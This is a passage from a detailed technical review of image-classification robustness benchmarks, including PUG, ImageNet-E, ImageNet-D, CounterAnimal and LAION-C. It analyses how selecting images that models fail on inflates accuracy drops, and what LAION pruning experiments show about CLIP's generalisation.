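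How robust CLIP appears depends on the baseline. On PUG's backgrounds, its accuracy is close to ViT-Large's, but it is 13 points less accurate on photographs, so its drop from photographs to rendered scenes is smaller. On ImageNet-E, where the baseline is the same photograph before editing, CLIP lost more accuracy than a comparable ImageNet-trained network. Both results would make sense if CLIP is robust to the look of rendered images but has no advantage when only the background changes.

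The team found no significant relation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on PUG, but with only 11 models even a moderate relation could go undetected. PUG also has only about five objects per class. Models can misclassify a strange-looking 3D banjo in every background and at every size, so the 88,328 images provide much less independent evidence than the same number of images of different objects would. According to the datasheet, nobody filtered the images for occlusion, so a new background or camera angle may hide part of the object.

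PUG: Animals makes better use of the engine's control by including every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles. The Meta team trained a ResNet-50 on 50 of the backgrounds and tested it on the other 14. It scored over 99% on the training images but 80% on the test images. The animals were the same in both sets, so the new backgrounds must have caused the drop. This shows the effect clearly, but only for a network trained on 70 digital animals.

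Another set, PUG: SPAR, tests position. CLIP-type models had to choose between two captions that differed only in whether a single animal was on the left or the right. They scored between 47% and 52%, about the same as guessing. Ordinary classification sets cannot reveal this weakness, because an elephant has the same label on either side of the image.

### Why filtered sets produce larger drops

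EfficientNet-L2 lost an average of 4.9 points on ImageNet-E but scored 49 points lower on ImageNet-Hard than on ordinary ImageNet. The second drop is larger mainly because ImageNet-Hard, like the later ImageNet-D, keeps only images that chosen models misclassified, while ImageNet-E keeps its edited images whether or not models misclassify them.

Keeping only the edited images that a model gets wrong can exaggerate the effect of the edit. For example, a model might classify 90 of 100 photographs correctly, but only 80 after an edit, a drop of 10 percentage points. If researchers keep only the 20 edited images that it got wrong, its accuracy on them is zero, 90 points below its accuracy on the original photographs, although neither the model nor the edit has changed. Other models also score low on those 20 images if they tend to make the same mistakes.

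For one version of ImageNet-E, Li and colleagues steered the backgrounds towards whatever made a separate classifier fail, instead of towards complexity. Across seven smaller networks, complex backgrounds lowered accuracy by an average of 9.2 points and the misleading ones lowered it by 27.9. Searching for failures therefore tripled the drop, even though none of these seven networks guided the search. Some of the misleading backgrounds may contain shapes that resemble another class, in which case part of the drop would be a labelling problem.

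LANCE and ImageNet* select in the opposite direction, because they use CLIP to discard images that do not match their descriptions. This removes failed edits but probably also some good images that are hard to recognise. The filtering may therefore make their accuracy drops somewhat too small, although unintended changes to the images make them too large. The unfiltered figures are still the better guide to how often a given change will cause an error.

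### Newer generators

*CNS-Bench* (2025) extends the method by using diffusion models to increase a change gradually, such as from light to heavy snow, and tests more than 40 ImageNet classifiers. Testing at a single strength can mislead, because one classifier may do better in light snow and another in heavy snow. The paper mainly argues that benchmarks should measure the whole range. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) applies attribute editing to segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel instead of naming one object.

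Edits have also become cheap. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used the image editor Qwen-Image-3.0 to make counterfactual pictures for training vision-language models. The instructions allowed only one object or attribute to change. The paper counts 4,396 of 5,079 attempts as successful, at a total cost of about 643 yuan, or roughly 0.15 yuan per successful image.

Editors still often alter unrelated objects or the background when changing one attribute. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) introduces SEAM-Bench to test whether an editor leaves the other attributes alone. The benchmark has 316 pairs of descriptions that differ in one attribute, such as colour, action or material.

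SEAM-Bench tests image editors, and the Qwen-Image pictures are training material, so neither repeats the 2023 comparisons of classifiers. It is still unclear whether CLIP's larger losses on ImageNet-E and LANCE would appear again with cleaner edits, or with newer foundation vision models such as SigLIP 2 and DINOv3. Running those models on the edited images and on unedited controls from the same generator would help answer this.

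## ImageNet-D: diffusion images kept because models fail on them, 2024

In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) also tested models on generated images, but chose the hardest ones they could find. They used Stable Diffusion to make a large pool of pictures of objects in unusual settings, then kept only those that four models all misclassified. Ordinary classifiers and CLIP models not used in the selection score between 7% and 22% on the final set.

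These scores are about as low as the early results on ImageNet-A, but they partly reflect how the images were selected. CLIP ViT-L/14 had classified about 95% of the pool correctly before the selection.

An earlier, unrelated dataset is also called ImageNet-D. Its images come from DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings and drawings. Scores on the two datasets are not comparable.

### From 61,811 combinations to 4,835 images

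Zhang and colleagues started with the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. They paired each class with each of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials from Broden, a dataset of labelled visual concepts, which gave 61,811 combinations. Typical prompts are "A backpack in the wheat field", "A knitted backpack" and "A backpack made of leather". Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated the images, and the class named in the prompt became the label.

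The researchers then looked for shared failures, images that several surrogate models all misclassify. They used four surrogates: CLIP ViT-L/14, its 336-pixel version, a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Using several surrogates improves on ImageNet-Hard, which depended on the mistakes of one CLIP model. But three of the four are CLIP models, and two of those differ mainly in input size, so they don't provide four independent checks.

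Selecting images that models misclassify also selects those where Stable Diffusion failed to draw the object in the prompt. Suppose that 1% of the generated images had this flaw (an invented figure). CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified only about 4% of the images with unusual backgrounds, so the flawed images could make up a quarter of its failures. People therefore had to check the images.

Graduate students did the first round. The researchers then tested the labels on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. According to the supplement to *ImageNet-D* (2024), workers answered whether they could recognise the named object in each picture and whether the object shown could be used as the named object. A yes to either question was enough. The second question is lenient because, for example, a bench can be used as a chair.

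Ten workers judged each image, in tasks of up to 20 images. Every task included a picture that clearly showed the named object, one that clearly did not, and two that appeared twice. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed these checks. The remaining 679 workers completed 1,540 tasks and reached 91.09% agreement.

That figure comes from a sample of the images. As with ImageNet-Hard, it is not a human score, because the workers only judged a label they were given. A fair number of the labels may also be doubtful, in which case a model can be marked wrong for a sensible answer.

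The final set has 4,835 images: 3,764 with unusual backgrounds, 498 with unusual textures and 573 with unusual materials. The background images make up 78% of the set, so they largely determine a model's overall score. The number of images per class also varies widely.

### Accuracy before and after selection

Before selection, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 95.79% on the generated background images, 94.02% on the texture images and 93.75% on the material images. It scored 74.64% on ImageNet photographs and 66.91% on ObjectNet. The generated images were therefore generally easier for this model than ImageNet photographs, by about 21 points for backgrounds and 19 for textures and materials.

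One likely reason is that a prompt naming a single object tends to produce a clear, typical example of it. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) found something similar with industrial images. Classifiers trained on real pictures were tested on about 50 hand-picked generated images per method. They found between 11% and 45% more of the target images among the generated pictures than among real ones.

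CLIP may also have an advantage on images generated by Stable Diffusion. Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, tested a smaller zero-shot CLIP model, which scored 68.3% on real ImageNet photographs and 71.9% on Stable Diffusion's versions of the same classes. They attributed the higher score to the generator's use of CLIP's own encoders. Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead uses a text encoder from OpenCLIP, which is less closely related to the CLIP models in Zhang and colleagues' study.

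The pool may have been much harder for ImageNet-trained networks. Bansal and Grover tested a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, and its accuracy fell from 81.3% on real images to 64.1% on generated ones. In *CNS-Bench*, a ResNet-50 scored 68% on plain Stable Diffusion images of 100 classes. Zhang and colleagues report pool accuracy only for CLIP ViT-L/14, so their results don't show how much the unusual settings hurt a ResNet or an ordinary vision transformer on average.

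The next table shows scores after selection for six models that were not surrogates.

| Top-1 accuracy | ImageNet | ImageNet-D, all | Backgrounds | Textures | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.66% | 12.64% | 12.38% | 13.65% | 13.44% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.14% | 12.00% | 10.49% | 16.87% | 17.63% |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.67% | 9.27% | 7.68% | 14.06% | 15.53% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.48% | 21.96% | 21.47% | 21.29% | 25.83% |
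| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.06% | 21.61% | 18.73% | 33.33% | 30.37% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 21.90% | 20.64% | 22.89% | 29.32% |

The ImageNet scores are lower than usual for these networks, probably because the scores cover only the 113 shared classes. Accuracy on ImageNet-D is about 41 to 60 points lower than on ImageNet. Two multimodal language models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, scored 49.65% and 71.96%, but they only had to choose between two labels.

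Keeping only the images that models fail on can exaggerate a small loss, and it can also make very different models look equally weak. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 valid pictures of objects in odd settings, and the surrogate models all misclassify 300 of them. Two new models, A and B, each classify 66 of those 300 correctly, but of the other 9,700, A gets 9,234 right and B gets 5,934.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
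|---|---|---|
| Same objects in plain settings | 96% | 96% |
| All 10,000 pictures in odd settings | 93% | 60% |
| The 300 selected pictures | 22% | 22% |

Odd settings lower model A's accuracy by three points and model B's by 36. On the selected pictures, both have a gap of 74 points. Someone who saw only the selected set would conclude that the models are equally fragile and would greatly overestimate how often model A fails.

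ImageNet-D includes only images that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified, so its background images make up at most 4.2% of the background pool. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 79% of these images, which accounts for at most 3.3 percentage points of error on the whole pool. The model may also have misclassified background images that ImageNet-D leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues point out that models score lower on ImageNet-D than on ObjectNet, even though ObjectNet changes several things at once and ImageNet-D changes only one. This is weak evidence about how difficult the changes are, because ImageNet-D keeps images that models fail on, while ObjectNet keeps its photographs whether or not models get them right. Before this selection, CLIP ViT-L/14 did far better on the generated images than on ObjectNet.

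In a control experiment in the same paper, the researchers applied their selection method to ordinary ImageNet photographs, keeping the shared failures of surrogate models. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.09% on these, about half its score on ImageNet-D. The researchers took this as evidence that generated images are nearly as good as natural ones for finding images that new models fail on. The result is also evidence that selection can produce a very low score without a diffusion model or unusual backgrounds.

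The comparison isn't perfectly even, because people checked the generated images, while the ImageNet failures probably include mislabelled photographs that would lower any model's score. Still, the control shows that CLIP ViT-B/16's 46-point gap can't be treated as the effect of changing backgrounds, textures and materials.

Developers who want to measure the average effect need the pool of images from before selection. The user zcs15 released *ImageNet-D* on Hugging Face with folders for the three groups of selected images and a folder of questions, but no folder for the pool. A developer could generate a similar pool from the prompts, but the images would differ.

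### Do the failures carry over to new models?

Zhang and colleagues say that a useful hard test set should also be hard for models that weren't used to build it, and they tested whether ImageNet-D is. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that they simply collected CLIP's mistakes.

The researchers built trial sets from images that one to eight surrogate models all misclassified, then measured the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, none of which was a surrogate. Accuracy fell as they added surrogates, but more slowly after the fourth, so they used four. The trend was the same for backgrounds, textures and materials. ResNet-101 and ViT-L/16 also scored low on the final set, which is further evidence that the failures transfer to other models.

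Failures also transfer between models on ordinary photographs. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven very different models on the ImageNet validation set, including CLIP, a vision transformer and a heavily compressed network. At most one model was wrong on 46.0% of the images, and at most one was right on 11.5%. If all images were equally hard and the models made their mistakes independently, very few images would fall into the second group.

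Meding and colleagues report that bad labels explain only a small part of this pattern. People can also see much of the difficulty. When participants were shown one image that the networks always got right and one that the networks always got wrong, they picked the easier one 81% of the time.

Some images are hard for nearly every model. Shared failures are a good way to find them, but such images are less useful for telling models apart. When Meding and colleagues removed the images that nearly all models got right or wrong, many pairs of models made almost unrelated errors on the rest. The interesting differences were in images of medium difficulty, which selection by shared failures tends to discard.

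Among the three CLIP models in the table, ViT-B/16 beats ViT-B/32 by four points on ImageNet and by 11 on ObjectNet (54.87% against 43.67%), but by only 0.3 points on ImageNet-D. ViT-B/16 may be no better at handling odd settings, but it is more likely that selecting images because models fail on them hides its advantage. ViT-B/16 is closer in accuracy to the ViT-L/14 surrogate than the other two are, and stronger models may share more of each other's remaining mistakes.

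Research on language tests gives another reason to be careful when comparing families of models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered test questions with 18 models. Stronger filtering models lowered all models' scores more. In smaller experiments with questions collected to defeat a particular model, that model's scores fell most. Three of ImageNet-D's four surrogates were CLIP models, so the set may understate how much better other CLIP models are than ImageNet-trained networks, though CLIP's scores are still about twice as high.

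### Augmentation, pretraining and misleading backgrounds

Some of the mistakes appear to come from the background. CLIP ViT-L/14 classified a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket and a bench in a swimming pool as swimming trunks. When the researchers used CLIP to find the ImageNet photographs most similar to some of the generated images, it often returned pictures with the same background, or an object that belongs in it, instead of pictures of the same object. These are selected examples, so they do not show how many of the errors the background causes.

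Results for data augmentation also differed between ImageNet-D and ImageNet-C. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four versions trained to be more robust using SIN, ANT, AugMix and DeepAugment. SIN uses photographs repainted with artistic textures, ANT adds noise designed to confuse the network, and DeepAugment distorts photographs by passing them through altered image-processing networks. Lower mean corruption error is better.

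| ResNet-50 version | ImageNet | ImageNet-C, mean corruption error | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.82% | 81.74 | 10.22% |
| SIN | 63.42% | 78.45 | 8.81% |
| AugMix | 66.88% | 74.70 | 8.75% |
| ANT | 65.95% | 76.74 | 10.09% |
| DeepAugment | 66.54% | 70.31 | 9.37% |

All four methods helped on ImageNet-C, but none helped on ImageNet-D. Learning to cope with noise and blur apparently does not help a model recognize objects in unusual settings, such as a plunger on a badminton court. The evidence is limited, however, because ResNet-50 was a surrogate model used to select the images, so a network of the same design had already failed on them. The ordinary version's score is not zero, presumably because it is a different copy of the network. The best and worst versions differ by about 70 images. On OOD-CV, whose photographs were not chosen because models failed on them,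 AugMix brought gains of a few points for unfamiliar contexts.

Changing the architecture had mixed effects. Swin and ConvNeXt did better than an ordinary vision transformer on the background images but slightly worse on textures and materials. Pretraining on more data helped more. A ConvNeXt first trained on ImageNet-22K, a much larger version of ImageNet, beat one trained only on the standard version in all three groups, especially backgrounds.

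That comparison covers only one pair of networks, but *CNS-Bench* found a similar pattern with generated images that were not selected for being misclassified. It measured how much accuracy versions of ViT-B/16 lose under changes of weather and style, relative to AlexNet's loss, so lower scores are better. The version trained only on ImageNet labels scored 0.926, and the one pretrained on a larger labelled collection scored 0.722. A version that first learned from ImageNet pictures without their labels scored 0.636, so more data helps, but the way a model learns from its data can matter as much.

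### Better recognition or familiarity with Stable Diffusion?

The largest improvement on ImageNet-D came from training on generated images. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a ResNet-18 on the original ImageNet images, each for ten more passes through its data. The first copy also trained on Synthetic-easy, a set of 111,098 pool images that the surrogates had classified correctly. The second trained on the same number of extra ImageNet photographs instead, matched class by class, and the third had no extra images.

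| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra images | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.60% |
| Extra ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.40% |
| Synthetic-easy images | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

The network trained on easy generated images scored 27.86% on the hard ones, higher than any of the CLIP models in the earlier table. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on varied combinations of objects and settings can make a model more robust. Their best evidence comes from ObjectNet's real photographs, where training on the generated images gave a score 1.34 points higher than training on the extra photographs, although the generated images helped less on ImageNet.

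But the advantage on ImageNet-D is 17.5 points, about 13 times as large. ObjectNet also shows objects in odd settings, so if the network had simply become better at recognising objects in such settings, it would probably have improved more on ObjectNet. The training and test images for ImageNet-D were made with the same generator, the same kinds of prompt and the same lists of backgrounds, textures and materials, and much of the gain probably comes from familiarity with these.

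Generated pictures have a recognisable look that a network can learn. In *Premonition* (2024), researchers trained classifiers to separate Stable Diffusion images from real ones, and found the task easy even when the test pictures showed different subjects from the training pictures. *DiffClass* (2024) describes a resulting problem in a network that had learned its earlier classes from generated images and its newest classes from real photographs. When the network was tested on real photographs of the earlier classes, most of its mistakes were to assign them to the newest classes, because it was partly sorting pictures by whether they were real.

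The ResNet-18 could have used a similar shortcut. Its generated training images covered only 113 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it could have learned that any image with a Stable Diffusion look belongs to one of those 113, as every image in ImageNet-D does. If the network was choosing among all 1,000 classes, ruling out the other 887 would have raised its score without making it any better at telling a ladle from a bowl. Zhang and colleagues did not test for this. Restricting all three versions to the 113 classes would show how much of the gain disappears.

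A network can still learn something useful by becoming familiar with a generator's pictures. Vendrow and colleagues found that plates in Stable Diffusion's pictures are usually empty, while those in ImageNet usually hold food. A network that learns to recognise empty plates from generated pictures should also recognise real ones. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) supports distinguishing a generator's flaws from the content of its pictures. In its experiments, flaws harmed training for ImageNet classes only when they were fairly strong, and differences in content also explained why generated images were worse training material than real ones.

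*Mind the Gap Between Synthetic and Real* (2024) reports a related result, that networks trained on Stable Diffusion images were 23 points less accurate than networks trained on real photographs of the same 100 classes. Repainting both sets of images to remove differences in fine texture did not close the gap. Prompting with real photographs instead of text raised accuracy by 26 points over a weaker generated baseline. Photographs carry much more information than text about what a real scene contains, so the content of generated images seems to matter a good deal.

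Some direct evidence also suggests that training on generated images helps with real ones. *CNS-Bench* fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mixture of generated images and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 27.34% to 37.57%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by two points. ImageNet-R's pictures are of real artworks and objects, so the network had learned something that applies beyond Stable Diffusion's images. But the generated images included cartoons, sculptures, graffiti and tattoos, the same styles that make up much of ImageNet-R. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can learn a particular style from generated examples, but weaker evidence that such training helps with changes the examples do not cover.

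Both successful experiments kept real photographs in the training data. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024), a ResNet-50 trained only on 1.2 million generated images scored 42.89% on ordinary images, compared with 80.12% for one trained on real photographs. The model trained on generated images was also much more vulnerable to deliberate attacks and image noise. Across the paper's tests, mixing real and generated images gave the best robustness.

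The ResNet-18's only confirmed gain on real photographs is the 1.34 points on ObjectNet. Its rise to 27.86% on ImageNet-D still shows that a small network can learn to classify some of these hard images, even though the surrogates had correctly classified all the generated images added to its ImageNet training data.

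## Distortions and photographs chosen to differ from web training data, 2023 to 2025

Training on easy Stable Diffusion images helped a ResNet-18 much more with other Stable Diffusion images than with photographs. CLIP's high scores on sketches and cartoons could likewise come from training on similar images, since the web is full of both. Radford and colleagues raised this possibility in 2021, but OpenAI kept CLIP's training images private, so outsiders could not test it directly. With LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web, researchers could remove chosen images, train CLIP again and measure the difference.

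### Removing images that resemble the test sets

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how closely LAION's images resemble those in the older test sets. They compared images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP image embeddings, which reflects both content and style. To save computing time, they first removed near-duplicates within LAION, leaving about 200 million images.

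The similarity between a sketch and its nearest image in LAION predicted CLIP's accuracy well. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-copy in LAION. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. The correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher accuracy, because drawings that are widely copied on the web may also be clearer.

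The researchers therefore changed the training data. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the test image. For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a teapot had a similarity of 0.60, and LAION had pictures at 0.95, 0.72 and 0.55 (invented numbers), they would delete the first two. They then added ImageNet's training images to each pruned version of LAION and trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on it from scratch.

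| Lookalikes removed | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% | 23.33% | 43.99% |
| Of ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% | 22.70% | 44.12% |
| Of ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% | 23.44% | 45.08% |
| Of ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 68.75% | 50.14% | 72.82% | 22.70% | 43.73% |
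| Of all six test sets studied | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% | 22.15% | 44.39% |

Removing images that closely resemble ImageNet-Sketch from the LAION training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP, would score about 14% on the sketches, roughly 36 points below CLIP. The close lookalikes therefore explain only a small part of the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that other properties of LAION, such as its size and variety, must matter more.

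However, the experiment removed only the closest images. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats stayed in the training data, and CLIP might have combined what it learned from them with what it learned from photographs of dogs. The researchers acknowledged this limitation, but removing a whole style would require a reliable way to recognise it, which they did not have in 2023.

### Removing drawings and paintings altogether

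A year later, much the same group built such a classifier in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 images from existing test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They then sorted the 200 million images with CLIP-based classifiers, set strictly enough that about 98% of the images accepted for a category should belong to it. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million, and left most of the images out of both.

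They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. The table gives average accuracy on these cleaned sets for CLIP models trained on equally large collections. The renditions come from seven test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
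| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |

The second row is the strongest evidence. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions barely changed accuracy on natural images but more than doubled it on renditions, so the low score in the first row doesn't mean that filtering made the model worse in general. For collections of 4 million to 57 million images, accuracy on most rendition sets stayed at around 40% of the level that a random sample gave. The true loss from filtering could be slightly larger, because a 2% error rate means LAION-Natural still contains about a million other images.

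The two experiments are compatible, although the researchers say the later one directly challenges the 2023 conclusion. At least 6.4% of the images in the most heavily pruned 2023 collection were renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning, so that model was still trained on millions of drawings. CLIP can manage without a training picture that closely resembles a particular test sketch, as long as its training data includes plenty of drawings. Training on images in the same style explains much of how models caught up on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

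Similar training images explain less of CLIP's performance on photographs. On ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, CLIP trained only on natural images matched ordinary LAION-trained models with the same ImageNet accuracy. In the 2023 experiment, removing training images that closely resembled ObjectNet's lowered CLIP's score on that benchmark by only 0.3 points. CLIP's advantage on ObjectNet therefore does not depend on drawings or close lookalikes. It could still depend on the untidy photographs common on the web, which neither experiment removed.

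### CounterAnimal: photographs grouped by CLIP's errors

Training on web photographs may also teach CLIP to rely on misleading cues. If most polar bears on the web stand on snow, a model can learn to rely on the snow to recognize them. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, which tests for this reliance using real photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings.

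The team chose a range of ImageNet animal classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs for each. They deleted photographs that were mislabelled or damaged, showed several kinds of animal, or showed an animal that was mostly hidden or small in the frame. They then labelled the backgrounds with categories such as snow, grass, water, sky and a person's hand. They tested an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M on the photographs, and kept a class if the model's accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy became the class's easy group, and those with the background that gave the lowest became its hard group. The dataset has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animal classes. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

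This selection is milder than the one behind ImageNet-A or ImageNet-D, because the hard groups also include photographs that the surrogate classified correctly. But the groups still reflect the surrogate's accuracy, not how often an animal appears in a setting. The first version of the paper, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* (2024), called the groups "common" and "counter". Under those names, indoors is the common place for a scorpion and outdoors is the unusual one.

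The selection also exaggerates the surrogate's own drop. Groups average about 145 photographs, few enough that chance alone can easily produce a five-point difference between two backgrounds. Picking the best and worst of several backgrounds makes such chance differences larger. The surrogate lost 30.2 points, while CLIP models with the same architecture but other training data lost 22 to 24.

### Whether the gap is specific to CLIP

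Wang and colleagues report that ImageNet-trained networks are more robust than CLIP on these photographs, the opposite of the usual result. The next table pairs CLIP models with ImageNet-trained networks of similar accuracy on the easy group.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.08% | 56.56% | 16.5 points |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.37% | 56.12% | 17.3 points |
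| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp | 80.36% | 64.24% | 16.1 points |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.44% | 66.07% | 15.4 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.1 points |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97% | 74.98% | 10.0 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.4 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.7 points |

The drops in accuracy are nearly equal in two of the four pairs, and in the other two the CLIP model loses about two and five points more. Every ImageNet-trained network in the study also lost accuracy, from 7.7 points for ConvNeXt-L to 20.3 for AlexNet. The hard photographs are therefore harder for both kinds of model, and only a small part of the drop seems specific to CLIP. The longer list in the first version of the paper includes a large CLIP model, trained on carefully filtered data, that lost only 6.6 points, less than any ImageNet-trained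 network.

The choice of surrogate could explain the remaining difference. Wang and colleagues chose a CLIP model to expose CLIP's tendencies, and they say their method works for any model. If so, groups based on a ResNet-50's errors should put ImageNet-trained networks at a similar disadvantage. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), which compared models on ten visual factors, reports that CLIP models were generally more robust on six of them but followed the same trend as other models on background. This result also gives no reason to think backgrounds are a special weakness of CLIP.

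Comparisons between CLIP models are more informative because the surrogate puts all of them at a disadvantage. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrank from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. Filtering the training data also helped, with ViT-L/14 losing 16.0 points when trained on LAION-2B and 9.4 when trained on DataComp. Training ViT-L/14 on LAION-2B instead of the much smaller LAION-400M reduced its drop by less than two points.

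Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on CLIP's error rate in a simplified model with two classes, where each image has one number for the animal and one for the background. During training, the background matches the class with probability p, which is close to 1. The animal's signal has strength 1 and variance σ², and the background's signal has a strength μ of at least (σ² + 2)/2. For test images whose background matches the wrong class, the error rate is at least 1 − Φ(κ), apart from a term that vanishes as the training set grows. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and κ is a fraction with numerator σ² + 2 − 2μp. Because p is close to 1, the numerator is about zero or negative, so Φ(κ) is at most about one half and the model gets at least about half of these images wrong.

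The proof shows that CLIP's training method does not protect it from a background that is strong and nearly always matches the class, but it does not show that learning from labels would be safer. In an experiment with artificially coloured backgrounds, CLIP was no more robust when fine-tuned with its own objective than with ordinary fine-tuning, which again suggests that the two methods are about equally vulnerable.

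Later work questions whether backgrounds cause the drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with and without OCCAM, a method that isolates the object from its surroundings. OCCAM hardly changed the gaps of about 10 and 6 points for two strong CLIP models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species. The surrogate's 46-point drop from easy to hard vulture photographs could also have little to do with the background. The easy photographs, taken against the sky, probably show spread wings from below, while the hard ones, taken against a tree, probably show a perched bird.

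The team also tested two multimodal language models, which had to choose among 20 easily confused classes. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 39.7% and LLaVA's from 40.1% to 30.1%. LLaVA lost a quarter of its correct answers, a larger share than OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 lost. This comparison is uncertain because the CLIP scores listed for the 20-class test are identical to those for the 1,000-class test, which may be a copying error.

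### LAION-C: six distortions that should be rare on the web

CounterAnimal's photographs could still resemble some of CLIP's training data, since people post pictures of polar bears on grass. Artificial images offer more control over this resemblance. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created *LAION-C* to replace ImageNet-C, whose blur, noise and compression damage are common on the web. They started with a larger pool of distortions and chose six that seemed unlikely to occur even in web-scale collections.

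| Distortion | What the program does | Mildest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions, by 8% of the width | 20 regions, by 200% of the width |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments | 224 columns | 60 columns |
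| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Scatters 16-pixel patches of other photographs over the picture | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of alternate cells in a 14-by-14 grid | By 50 | By 150 to 255 |

Li and colleagues describe the mosaic numbers as tiles per side in one place and as tile sizes in another. Only tile size fits the results, because accuracy falls as the numbers rise and larger tiles hide more detail.

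The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set. The team grouped 285 of its classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat, chair and tool, so that people could take the same test. They removed photographs that also showed an object from another of the 16 classes. That left 273 photographs per class, or 4,368 in total, and applying six distortions at five levels each produced 131,040 images. The researchers set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a ViT-B network scored no better than chance, about 6% with 16 classes.

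The evaluation covered 58 vision models. The strongest had been pretrained on large datasets and then trained on ImageNet's labels, so these scores do not show how well zero-shot CLIP would perform.

### How far LAION-C is from LAION

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C's images differ more from LAION than ImageNet-C's do. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related ideas, and easily found pictures with similar blur, noise, snow and digital damage. This is good evidence that LAION already contains images like ImageNet-C's, but they don't report searching for their own distortions. These include deliberate glitches and mosaics made of small photographs, both of which are popular kinds of picture. The team took inspiration for its glitches from a program that a GitHub user had published for making them. Searching LAION for "photomosaic"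 and "glitch art" would be a fairer test of whether LAION-C is new.

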